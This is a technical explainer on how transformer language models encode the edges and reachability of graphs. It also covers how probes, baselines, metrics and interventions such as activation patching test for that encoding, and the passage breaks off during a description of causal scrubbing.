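# How transformer language models encode the edges and reachability of a graph, and how probes detect it

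## Graphs, transformer layers and what it means to encode a graph

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind GPT and most other current language models. It trains on sequences of tokens, yet it can learn to name a route across a map, finish a proof or put software calls in a workable order. Each of these tasks has an underlying graph, a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Researchers have looked for such graphs in the models' weights and intermediate layers. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained on a model's internal vectors to predict a property such as whether two nodes are joined.

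### Adjacency and reachability

Take five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, and four directed edges: 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 1→5. Direction matters, so a traveller can go from 1 to 2 but not back. Adjacency is the relation that holds between two nodes when one edge joins them directly. Reachability holds when some path of edges, however long, leads from the first node to the second. By convention every node reaches itself, along a path of no edges. Both relations fit in a table of zeros and ones, with a row for the node of departure and a column for the node of arrival:

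```
A (adjacency)               R (reachability)

      to 1 2 3 4 5                to 1 2 3 4 5
from 1   0 1 0 0 1          from 1   1 1 1 1 1
from 2   0 0 1 0 0          from 2   0 1 1 1 0
from 3   0 0 0 1 0          from 3   0 0 1 1 0
from 4   0 0 0 0 0          from 4   0 0 0 1 0
from 5   0 0 0 0 0          from 5   0 0 0 0 1
```

R has twelve ones. Five lie on the diagonal, four repeat the edges in A, and the other three, (1,3), (2,4) and (1,4), have no edge of their own. Someone who knows only the four edges can find these three pairs only by joining edges, such as 1→2 with 2→3, which makes the pairs transitively reachable. The label depends on what one already knows, because someone who had seen the whole path 1→2→3 would have observed that 1 reaches 3.

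A standard way to compute R from A is repeated squaring. It starts with the matrix "I or A", where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix records which nodes can reach which in at most one step. Squaring it in yes-or-no arithmetic puts a one at (i,j) whenever there are ones at both (i,k) and (k,j) for some node k. The first squaring adds (1,3), through node 2, and (2,4), through node 3, but not (1,4), which takes three steps. The second squaring adds (1,4), because the matrix now has ones at (1,2) and (2,4), and the result is R. Including I preserves the shorter paths, whereas squaring A alone would give (1,3) and (2,4) but lose the four edges.

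In ordinary arithmetic, the same procedure counts walks. The (1,4) entry in the fourth power of I + A is 4, because a four-step walk from 1 to 4 has to pause once and can do so at any of the four nodes. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines j as reachable from i exactly when the (i,j) entry of a high enough power of such a matrix is positive.

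Each squaring doubles the path length covered, so about log₂ n squarings determine reachability between every pair of nodes in a graph of n nodes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) implements this in a transformer with two layers per squaring and eighteen more for bookkeeping, using blank padding tokens as scratch space. The depth needed therefore grows with log n. By the paper's count, 32 layers are enough to decide reachability in any graph of up to 128 nodes. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

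Finding a path requires both A and R. Suppose the traveller is at node 1 and wants to reach node 4. Row 1 of A has ones for nodes 2 and 5, and R shows that 4 is reachable from 2 but not from 5, so the traveller steps to 2. R alone is not enough, because 4 is also reachable from 3, but there is no edge from 1 to 3. In general, the traveller steps from the current node i to a node k for which A has a one at (i,k) and R has a one at (k, target). *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used this rule as the ideal against which to compare a trained transformer.

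### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and can be node names in a path-finding task. For example, the sequence 1 4 1 2 3 4 might mean "source 1, target 4, path 1, 2, 3, 4". At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training for next-token prediction adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training sequence. After 1 4 1, a model that has learned the example graph should give most of its probability to 2.

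For each position in the sequence the model keeps a vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, usually combined with information about the position itself. Each layer then adds to it. If h is the vector before a layer and h″ the vector after it, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

```
h′ = h + attention(h)
h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)
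```

where the attention step also draws on the vectors at other positions. Written out over all layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward parts have added so far. The value of this vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, and hidden states are what probes usually take as input. They have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

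Attention moves information between positions. The model multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. In GPT-style models, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In the example, the token at the third position of 1 4 1 is the current node, 1, and its embedding holds nothing about the destination, 4. Attention has to copy that information from one position to the left before the model can choose between 2 and 5.

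The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues describe these blocks as the place where models often retrieve stored facts, and "an edge leads from 1 to 2" is a fact of that sort. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into one score per token, and these scores become the probabilities.

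### A graph in the weights or in the prompt

An in-weights graph is a fixed graph that the model learned during training and stores in its parameters. The prompt 1 4 1 gives a source, a target and a current node but no edges, so any information the model has about the edges must come from training. An in-context graph is given in the prompt and can change from one prompt to the next. *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) describes one such format, which lists the node tokens, then each edge as a pair of tokens, then the query. For the example graph, the edge list would be 1 2, 2 3, 3 4, 1 5, and the query might be whether 1 and 4 are connected.

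Where to look for a graph's encoding depends on whether the model reads the graph in its prompt or has memorised it in training. Parameters stay the same from prompt to prompt, so they can hold at most a procedure for reading an in-context graph. The graph itself can exist only in the hidden states while the model runs. Results also do not carry over from one case to the other. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies a path-finding task on star-shaped graphs. Transformers trained on next-token prediction fail to learn this task when the prompt supplies the graph, even a tiny one. When the model instead memorised a single star-shaped graph of up to 50,000 nodes, it chose the right first step on paths it had never seen.

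### Three places a graph can sit

One place to store the edges is a weight matrix W. Each node gets a unit vector orthogonal to all the others, and W is the sum, over every edge u→v, of the outer product of u's vector with v's. Multiplying W by u's vector on the left and v's on the right gives one if the edge u→v exists and zero if it does not. If the node vectors are one-hot, W is the adjacency matrix A. The node vectors carry no information about the graph and serve only as lookup keys. Checking a reachable pair such as (1,4) takes three lookups in a row.

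A model can also encode a graph in its hidden states, in a form that a linear formula can read. For example, at the position where the model must choose its next node, some weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates might be high when node 4 is reachable from node 2 and low when it is not. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for adjacency encoded this way in graphs whose nodes are the steps of a proof.

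The remaining possibility is that the model arranges the node vectors so that nodes near each other in the graph get similar vectors. In the example, 2 would lie closer to 4 than 5 does, so to find a path from 1 to 4, the model could pick whichever neighbour of 1 is closer to 4, without a chain of lookups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory and contrast it with the edge table. In a directed graph, the model would also need another way to encode direction, because distance is symmetric and can't show which of 2 and 4 can reach the other.

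The three overlap in a real model. Node embeddings are weights and also the starting point of the hidden states, and an edge table in the weights can affect an answer only by changing the hidden states.

### Decodable, used, computed

"The model encodes the graph" can be a strong or weak claim. The weakest version is that the graph is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from hidden states, whether or not the model uses it.

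A linear readout is the usual standard for a probe because of the transformer's architecture. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that every layer reads from the residual stream by a linear projection and writes to it by addition. If a linear formula can extract a fact, the next layer's matrices can extract it too. With a more powerful probe, the risk is that the probe computes the fact itself. Given hidden states that held only the edges of many different graphs, a deep enough probe could learn to carry out the squarings and output reachability that the model never computed.

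However, a failed linear probe does not prove that a model doesn't encode a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists features that models store in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The result also depends on how the feature is defined. The survey describes a small GPT trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes scored 62 to 75% when predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

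A stronger claim is that the model uses the representation. Suppose a probe reads from a hidden state that node 2 reaches node 4 and node 5 does not. Researchers can change the hidden state during the run until the probe reads the reverse. The model should now step to 5 if its choice depends on that representation, and if it still steps to 2, the choice depends on something else. Lee and colleagues treat forming a representation and using it as logically separate claims, so they need separate tests. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had answered wrongly. A model can also use information that a given probe misses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects, in which swapping certain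 middle-layer vectors changed the count even though probes recovered little about the count from those vectors.

The strongest claim is that the model computes the graph property with a general algorithm, such as repeated squaring, that derives reachability from the edges. A model could instead store the twelve ones of R as a table and consult it at every step. The table would be decodable, and interventions on it would redirect the path, but it would be useless for any other graph. For an in-weights graph, testing pairs that the model can get only by joining segments can distinguish the two, such as (1,4) for a model trained only on the four edges. For in-context graphs, the test is to use kinds of graph absent from training. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs, and the models scored almost perfectly on new graphs from the same distribution. On graphs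 made of two separate ten-node chains, the share they got entirely right fell to nearly zero.

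## How a probe for graph structure is built and controlled

To test whether a graph can be decoded from a model's hidden states, researchers run the model on many inputs whose graphs they know, save the hidden states and train a probe to predict the edges from them. They then score the probe on graphs it has not seen. A probe can score well even if the model did not encode the graph, because the node names or the order of the prompt may reveal the edges, or because a powerful probe may compute the edges itself.

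### Graphs, positions and layers

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in 16-node trees. Each prompt lists the 15 edges of a new tree as pairs of tokens, source then target, followed by the goal and the root. The model must then output the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of trees outside its training data, which is good reason to expect that its hidden states encode the edges.

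The token position matters a great deal. For an edge from A to B, a probe could read the hidden state at A or the one at B. Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes on 8,000 examples to name both ends of the edge from a single hidden state, and tested them on another 8,000. The table gives their F1 scores, a measure defined below on which 1 is perfect:

| Position read | Embedding | After the first layer |
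|---|---|---|
| Source node, A | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Target node, B | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The embedding of B contains no information about A. The first layer's attention copies A's identity one position to the right, and from then on the hidden state at B contains the whole edge. Attention reaches only earlier positions, so B's identity can't be copied back to A. A researcher who probed only the source positions might therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not encode the edges.

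For the same reason, a hidden state can reflect only edges the prompt has already listed. Zhong and colleagues, whose nodes are statements in a proof, put each statement after the full problem so that its hidden states can contain information from the whole problem. A statement takes up several tokens, so they average the hidden states over those tokens to get one vector per node.

Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and plot the score against depth. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) warns that for models with the GPT-NeoX architecture, a standard software option returns the residual stream before each layer, but its last entry is the final layer's output after normalisation, not the raw output. A curve that includes this entry therefore mixes two kinds of vector. Jiang also warns against naming a "best layer" when several reach the maximum score, because the choice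 between them is arbitrary. Choosing a layer by its test score also inflates that score, so researchers should use a separate set of graphs to choose it.

### Labels and test graphs

The labels come from the known graph. The label of a pair of nodes is its entry in A for adjacency and its entry in R for reachability. A probe can also predict a number, such as the distance between two nodes (the fewest edges on a path between them) or a node's depth (the number of edges between it and the root of a tree). It makes sense to leave out pairs of a node with itself, because every node reaches itself and the probe could label these pairs correctly without detecting any graph structure.

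The training and test sets should contain different graphs, not just different pairs of nodes. Pairs from one graph share hidden states, so a probe trained on some of them may identify the graph and reproduce its other edges from memory, which could be mistaken for decoding them from the hidden states. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the same precaution in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where they probed hidden states from language models' step-by-step answers. They split the data by question rather than by state because states from one answer are strongly correlated.

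An in-weights graph makes a probe harder to control, because the graph's edges are the same for every prompt. A probe with one output per possible edge could learn a constant answer for each and score 100% without using the hidden state. Researchers can prevent this by holding out pairs of nodes from training. Even then, the probe may learn that some nodes have many edges and predict an edge for any held-out pair that includes one of them. Holding out whole nodes removes that clue, because the test pairs then contain only nodes that were not in the probe's training data.

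### From hidden states to edges

The most direct probe reads the whole graph from one hidden state h:

```
p(i→j) = σ(w_ij · h + b_ij)
```

The probe is a separate logistic regression for each possible edge, with its own weight vector w_ij and constant b_ij. The function σ turns each regression's output into a probability between 0 and 1. A graph of 16 nodes has 240 possible edges, so with the 128-dimensional hidden states of Brinkmann and colleagues' model, the full probe has 30,720 weights. They used this form to read the adjacency matrix of a stretch of path from a single hidden state, with an F1 of 0.93. Each regression is trained separately, so examples of the edge 3→7 don't help the probe detect 3→8. If the node numbers are random, each possible edge occurs in one tree out of 16, so 8,000 trees supply about 500 positive examples of it.

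A probe can instead take one vector per node and apply the same formula to every pair. Adding a score for the source to a score for the target is not enough. In the five-node example of the previous section, 1→5 and 2→3 are edges, while 1→3 and 2→5 are not. The sums for the two edges have the same total as the sums for the two non-edges, because both totals contain the source scores of 1 and 2 and the target scores of 3 and 5. No threshold can put both edges above it and both non-edges below. The formula has to make the two vectors interact, as a bilinear score does with a matrix M:

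```
s(i,j) = h_iᵀ M h_j
```

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used this score on sentences, where the nodes are words and the edges are grammatical dependencies, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Each word has one parent, so they converted the scores of all candidate parents into probabilities that sum to one. This works for trees, but when a node can have several parents, each pair of nodes needs its own yes-or-no probability, σ(s + b).

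Zhong and colleagues use a much smaller formula for adjacency, with one weight per dimension:

```
s(u,v) = w · |z_u − z_v|
```

Here z_u and z_v are the averaged node vectors, and the bars denote the absolute value of each coordinate of their difference. For 128-dimensional vectors, the probe has 128 weights, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted bilinear probe.

Distances ask more of the hidden states than edges do, because every pair of nodes has to be the right distance apart. Hewitt and Manning (2019) fit distances in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, also on sentences. Their structural probe is a matrix B that defines a distance between words:

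```
d(i,j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²
```

Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute difference between d(i,j) and the number of edges between words i and j in the sentence's tree. The researchers then recover edges from the distances by computing the minimum spanning tree, which joins all the words with the smallest total distance. For BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, this recovered 82.5% of the true edges. The hidden states had 1,024 dimensions, but a B that kept only 64 or 128 did as well as one that kept all of them, so the tree takes up a small part of the space.

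Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better in practice than plain ones, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. The five-node example is a tree if the directions of its edges are ignored. If each of its four edges gets its own axis and node 1 is at the origin, then node 2 is at (1,0,0,0), node 3 at (1,1,0,0), node 4 at (1,1,1,0) and node 5 at (0,0,0,1). The squared distance between any two nodes then equals the number of edges on the path between them, which is 4 for nodes 4 and 5. The same method works for every tree. Plain distances cannot fit a tree in which a node has three or more neighbours, because every two of those neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the node. Some graphs with cycles have no exact layout even with squared distances, such as the graph in which two nodes each have edges to the same three others. On such a graph, a structural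 probe cannot match every distance exactly, however well the model encodes the edges.

### Recovering direction

Swapping i and j negates h_i − h_j, which changes neither its absolute values nor its squared length. The absolute-difference probe and the structural probe therefore give 1→2 and 2→1 the same score, whatever the hidden states contain. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this loss of direction with "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", which the structural probe's distances do not distinguish.

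One remedy is a probe for depth. Hewitt and Manning fit another matrix so that the squared length of Bh_i matches the depth of word i, and each edge then runs from the shallower word to the deeper one. In the layout above, with node 1 as the root, node 3 has squared length 2, which is its depth. On BERT, the depth probe identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time. Zhong and colleagues use a weighted sum, w · z_v, and train it only to order nodes by depth, penalizing it whenever a node gets a lower value than one a step shallower. Depth can orient the edges of any graph without directed cycles, but not those of a cycle such as 1→2→3→1, because each node would have to be deeper than the one before it, making node 1 deeper than itself.

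A bilinear probe with an asymmetric matrix M can accept the edge 1→2 and reject 2→1, whether or not the edge is in a cycle, because h_iᵀ M h_j and h_jᵀ M h_i can differ.

Diego-Simón and colleagues' Polar Probe uses the same distance as the structural probe and adds the angle of the vector B(h_i − h_j). Training aligns the vectors for edges of one grammatical type, such as verb and subject, along a shared line at right angles to those of other types. Reversing an edge flips the vector, so the sign gives the edge's direction. If a graph has only one type of edge, this amounts to a depth probe, because measuring h_j − h_i along a fixed direction v gives v·h_j − v·h_i, the difference between two node scores. It therefore fails on cycles in the same way.

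### Scoring rare edges

A tree of 16 nodes has 15 edges among its 240 ordered pairs. A probe that always answers "no edge" is right about the other 225, an accuracy of 93.75%, and has found nothing. F1 avoids this by ignoring the non-edges that the probe correctly rejects. Let TP be the number of edges the probe finds, FP the number of non-edges it mistakes for edges, and FN the number of edges it misses. Then

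```
precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall    = TP / (TP + FN)
F1        = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
          = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
```

The probe that always predicts "no edge" has an F1 of zero. A probe that correctly identifies 12 of the 15 edges and predicts 8 false ones has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.69. Its accuracy is 95.4%, less than two percentage points above the first probe's.

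F1 still depends on how common the positive answer is. Always answering "edge" scores 0.12 on the tree, while always answering "reachable" scores 0.95 on a densely connected graph where 90% of pairs are reachable. An F1 for reachability is therefore hard to interpret without the score of this trivial answer.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-edge, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of edges found against the share of non-edges wrongly accepted as the threshold for predicting an edge falls. Giving every pair the same score yields a baseline of 0.5, however rare edges are, and a perfect ranking yields 1. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose AUROC because only 17% of the hidden states from one of their models, and 28% from the other, had the property they were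 probing for.

When edges are rare, AUROC can overstate how well a probe reconstructs a graph, so F1 is the better measure. Suppose ten of the tree's 225 non-edges score higher than every edge, and the other 215 score lower. The AUROC is 215/225, or 0.96, yet the probe's ten most confident predictions are all wrong, and no threshold gives an F1 above 0.75.

Rare edges also distort training, since a probe can reduce its average error by predicting "no edge" too often. Zhong and colleagues give positive examples extra weight in the loss, and Mehrafarin and Konstas train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

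Because every edge is also a reachable pair, a reachability probe needs a separate score on the transitive pairs, which are connected only by paths of two or more edges. The five-node example has 20 ordered pairs of different nodes, of which 4 are adjacent and 7 are reachable. A probe that detects only adjacency finds 4 of the 7 reachable pairs with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.73 on reachability. The separate score would show that it detects none of the three transitive pairs.

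### Measuring the layout without a trained probe

If a model places neighbouring nodes close together, simple geometry can detect it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, used two such measures on graphs that language models had to infer from their prompts. Each node gets one vector h_i, the average of its hidden states over a stretch of the prompt. The normalised Dirichlet energy is the share of all squared distance that falls on adjacent pairs:

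```
E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²  /  Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²
```

Both sums run over all pairs of nodes. Low energy means neighbours are close together compared with other pairs. Without the division, a model could lower the energy just by shrinking all its vectors.

The other measure, distance correlation, is the ordinary correlation, across all pairs of nodes, between the distance separating their vectors and their distance in the graph. A higher correlation means a better match. (Statisticians use the same name for a different quantity.) Lepori and colleagues compute the graph distance from grid coordinates, as the number of steps along rows and columns.

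Take four nodes joined in a line, 1–2–3–4, each with a vector of only one number:

| Positions of nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Adjacent pairs, squared distances | All pairs | Energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 20 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 20 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 0.40 |

Swapping the two middle nodes triples the energy to 0.45, which is hardly better than a random arrangement. The average over all ways of assigning the four positions is 0.5. In any graph, this average equals the share of node pairs that are adjacent, which here is three of six.

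Low energy does not guarantee that the edges are recoverable. If nodes 1 and 2 both sit at 0 and nodes 3 and 4 both sit at 1, the energy is 1/4, half the chance level, although nothing distinguishes node 1 from node 2. Both measures also ignore the direction of edges and weight all dimensions equally. Differences unrelated to the graph can therefore obscure a layout confined to 64 of 1,024 dimensions, like the one that Hewitt and Manning's probe found. The advantage of these measures is that they have no parameters to fit, whereas an unrestricted B for 1,024 dimensions has more than a million.

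### Controls for memorisation and chance

A probe's score needs comparing with what the same probe would get if the hidden states did not encode the graph. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test whether the probe has memorised its answers. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it wherever the word appears. The labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. For parts of speech, the random label is one of 45 tags. For edges, it is one of three rules: the word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model built on recurrent networks, and got these percentages:

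| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer identifies edges 3.3 points more accurately than the one without. But it learned the arbitrary rules even more accurately than the grammar, so its 92.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes dependencies.

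A probe for graph structure can learn the edges itself when the hidden states only identify the nodes. For example, one-hot node vectors, which contain a single one and zeros elsewhere, carry no information about the graph's edges. Yet a bilinear probe trained on them can reproduce any graph by setting its matrix M equal to the adjacency matrix A, and a structural probe can use the columns of B to place each node wherever the distances require. A suitable control is a random graph with the same nodes and the same number of edges. If the probe learns the random graph as well as the real one, its score on the real graph is not evidence that the model encodes the edges.

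Selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorising is easier in the first layer because words are easier to identify there. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This was the lowest selectivity in the comparison, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion about the probe. The paper questions the assumption that a good score on random labels must be due to the probe itself.

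Another control is to shuffle the labels across examples and retrain the probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this for an adjacency task, predicting whether two countries share a border, and averages the result over ten permutations. For numerical targets such as distance, it reports one minus the ratio of the error with real labels to the error with shuffled labels. If the probe is wrong by half an edge on average with real labels and by two edges with shuffled ones, the result is 0.75. Shuffling keeps the number of edges the same, so researchers can use it to detect a score that comes entirely from label frequencies or a small test set.

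Shuffling the training labels does not show that a probe is too weak to compute the answer itself, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the test labels and even the most powerful probe would fail on new graphs. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless take the collapse of their scores under shuffling as a sign that the probe's expressivity alone does not explain its success. The simplicity of their linear probes is better evidence for that conclusion.

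### Controls for the input

An untrained network still passes on much of its input. When Hewitt and Manning replaced a trained layer of ELMo with a randomly initialized one, the structural probe still recovered 59.8% of the edges. This baseline helps separate the structure that comes from training from the structure that comes from randomly mixing the words of a sentence. A probe does not always find structure in an untrained network. The Polar Probe reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on the types of grammatical links in trained language models, but only 0.50, which is chance level, in an untrained one.

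An input-only baseline predicts the labels from the prompt alone, or from the node names alone, to check whether a probe's result could come from the text rather than the hidden states. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, had language models choose a route in small symbolic worlds described in text, then tried to decode the route that the model had not chosen. The probe got 2.0% of the test pairs right, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. In a further experiment, Sion found that knowing the chosen option could be enough to work out the other by elimination, so even a successful probe might have decoded only the choice. When the graph is given in the prompt, the baseline must also be about as simple as the probe, because the prompt contains every edge and a baseline with a search algorithm would get every label right.

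Word position alone predicts many edges. Hewitt and Manning's simplest baseline, which joins each word to the next, gets 48.9% of the edges in English sentences right. A probe that had learned only word order could therefore appear to detect syntax. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that trained probes do rely on word position. They inserted adverbs between the subject and verb of sentences such as "The mouse moves", which leaves the grammatical link unchanged. With a gap of three words, the probes' accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points.

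This weakness is worse in graph prompts. An edge list puts the two ends of each edge side by side, with the source first, and consecutive nodes in a random walk are always adjacent in the graph. A probe that only detects which nodes are close together in the text would score well, and might even get the edge directions right. To rule this out, researchers can compare adjacent and non-adjacent pairs that are equally far apart in the text. They could also repeat the nodes in random order after the edges and read the hidden states at the repeated nodes.

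### When the probe computes the answer

None of these controls settles whether a probe for reachability has read the property or computed it. Suppose the hidden state of each node holds only its own edges, meaning its row and its column of A. A bilinear probe can choose M to multiply the row of i by the column of j, which gives

```
s(i,j) = Σ_k A_ik A_kj
```

The score for (i, j) is the number of two-step paths from i to j. In the five-node example, the score for (1, 3) is 1 because the only such path goes through node 2. The probe produces this score by combining two edges that the model represents separately.

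A probe with hidden layers can compute paths from edges. A unit that computes max(0, A_12 + A_23 − 1) outputs 1 only if both edges exist. One layer of such units can test every pair of edges that might join, and another can combine the results, so two layers can square the adjacency matrix once. About eight layers would be enough to find every path in a 16-node graph. Training may not find these weights, but Hewitt and Liang point out that an expressive enough probe can learn any task if it has enough data and the hidden states preserve the whole input. A direct check is to train the same probe on the adjacency matrix A. If it predicts reachability just as well from A, its score on the hidden states is no evidence that the model has joined any edges.

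The usual precaution is to limit the probe's capacity. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2% on the real labels, but from 92.8% to 80.6% on the control labels. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, left control accuracy at 93.4%. Barez and colleagues also recommend minimum description length, a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with its complexity, so a property counts as better encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

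### When a linear probe fails

Limiting the probe makes a high score more convincing, but it also makes a low score less convincing, because the probe's formula may be unable to express the edges. For one-hot node vectors, |z_u − z_v| has ones at u and v whether or not an edge joins them, so the absolute-difference score is w_u + w_v, which can express only that some nodes have more edges than others. A model could store a complete edge table in a weight matrix W and this probe would miss it, while a bilinear probe with M equal to W would recover every edge.

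A probe may also fail because it reads the wrong layer. Brinkmann and colleagues tried to decode the children of the current node at the position where their model predicts the next step. The F1 was zero after the fourth layer, 0.48 after the fifth and 0.98 after the sixth. If a linear probe fails at every layer, the encoding may be curved. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) still trains the probe to match tree distances but replaces the linear map with a kernel, a function that lets the probe fit curved arrangements too.

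A negative result is more convincing if the same procedure succeeds where the answer is known. For example, researchers can plant a graph in artificial vectors of the same size as the model's and check that the probe finds it. Sion included positive controls in a redesigned experiment with matched pairs of worlds. Within each pair, the model's choice and the vectors for the remaining options were identical but the correct answer differed, so a probe relying on elimination could score at most 50%. The probe passed the positive controls but scored 52.1% in the experiment itself, which is compatible with chance. Sion concludes only that this probe did not detect the unchosen route, not that the models had no representation of it.

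## Testing whether a decoded graph is used, with maze-solving models as the case

A model may not use a graph that a probe can decode, for several reasons. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a fact that an early layer used stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can detect such a fact even when no later computation uses it. A decodable fact may also be a by-product. If a model copies the names of two neighbouring nodes to one position for some other purpose, a probe can decode the edge there, whether or not the model uses it to choose a path. Researchers can intervene on the hidden states in several ways to test whether the model uses the graph.

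### Activation patching

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model has learned the five-node graph with edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 1→5. After the prompt 1 4 1 (source, target, current node), its next step should be to node 2, and after 1 5 1, to node 5.

1. Run the model on 1 4 1, the "clean" prompt, and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on 1 5 1, the "corrupted" prompt, and record D, the model's score for node 2 minus its score for node 5.
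3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the same position and layer. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record D again.

The effect of the patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

```
effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)
```

If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the effect can fall below 0 or above 1, because a patch can move D away from its clean value or past it.

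Repeating the patch at every position and layer shows where the information is. Before the first layer, only a patch at the second position changes the answer, because that position holds the one token that differs between the prompts. Once attention has copied the target to the third position, a patch there changes the answer too. But a hidden state contains many things, and a successful patch doesn't show which of them changed the answer. The patched vector might encode that 4 is reachable from 2, or just the answer, "step to 2".

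The direction of copying also matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean states into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient for the right answer, while copying corrupted states into the clean run tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads each copy the target, patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run may restore the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run may not change the answer because the other head still copies the target.

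Researchers can also patch a single direction, such as one found by a probe, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. This is more specific, but it can mislead. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 when an edge exists and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in every normal run, though later layers would respond if it changed. Patching along the direction (1,1) from a run with the edge into a run without it changes the state from (−1,0) to (0,1). The output changes only because the second coordinate changed, but the model appears to use the first. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common it is in practice.

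The state (0,1) never occurs in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many other kinds of intervention also produce hidden states outside the model's natural range. In its artificial examples, such states could activate hidden pathways and still give the result the hypothesis predicted.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation of what the parts of a model represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from an AI safety organisation, sets out the procedure. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of variables and matches each variable to a part of the model. One claim might be that a certain attention head's output represents the target node and nothing else. The algorithm then replaces that output with the same head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt that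 has the same target. If the claim is true, the swap should do no harm, however much the two prompts differ otherwise. Parts that the explanation treats as unimportant get their values from any random prompt. The algorithm makes all these swaps together, working back from the output to the input, and measures the loss, the error that training minimises:

```
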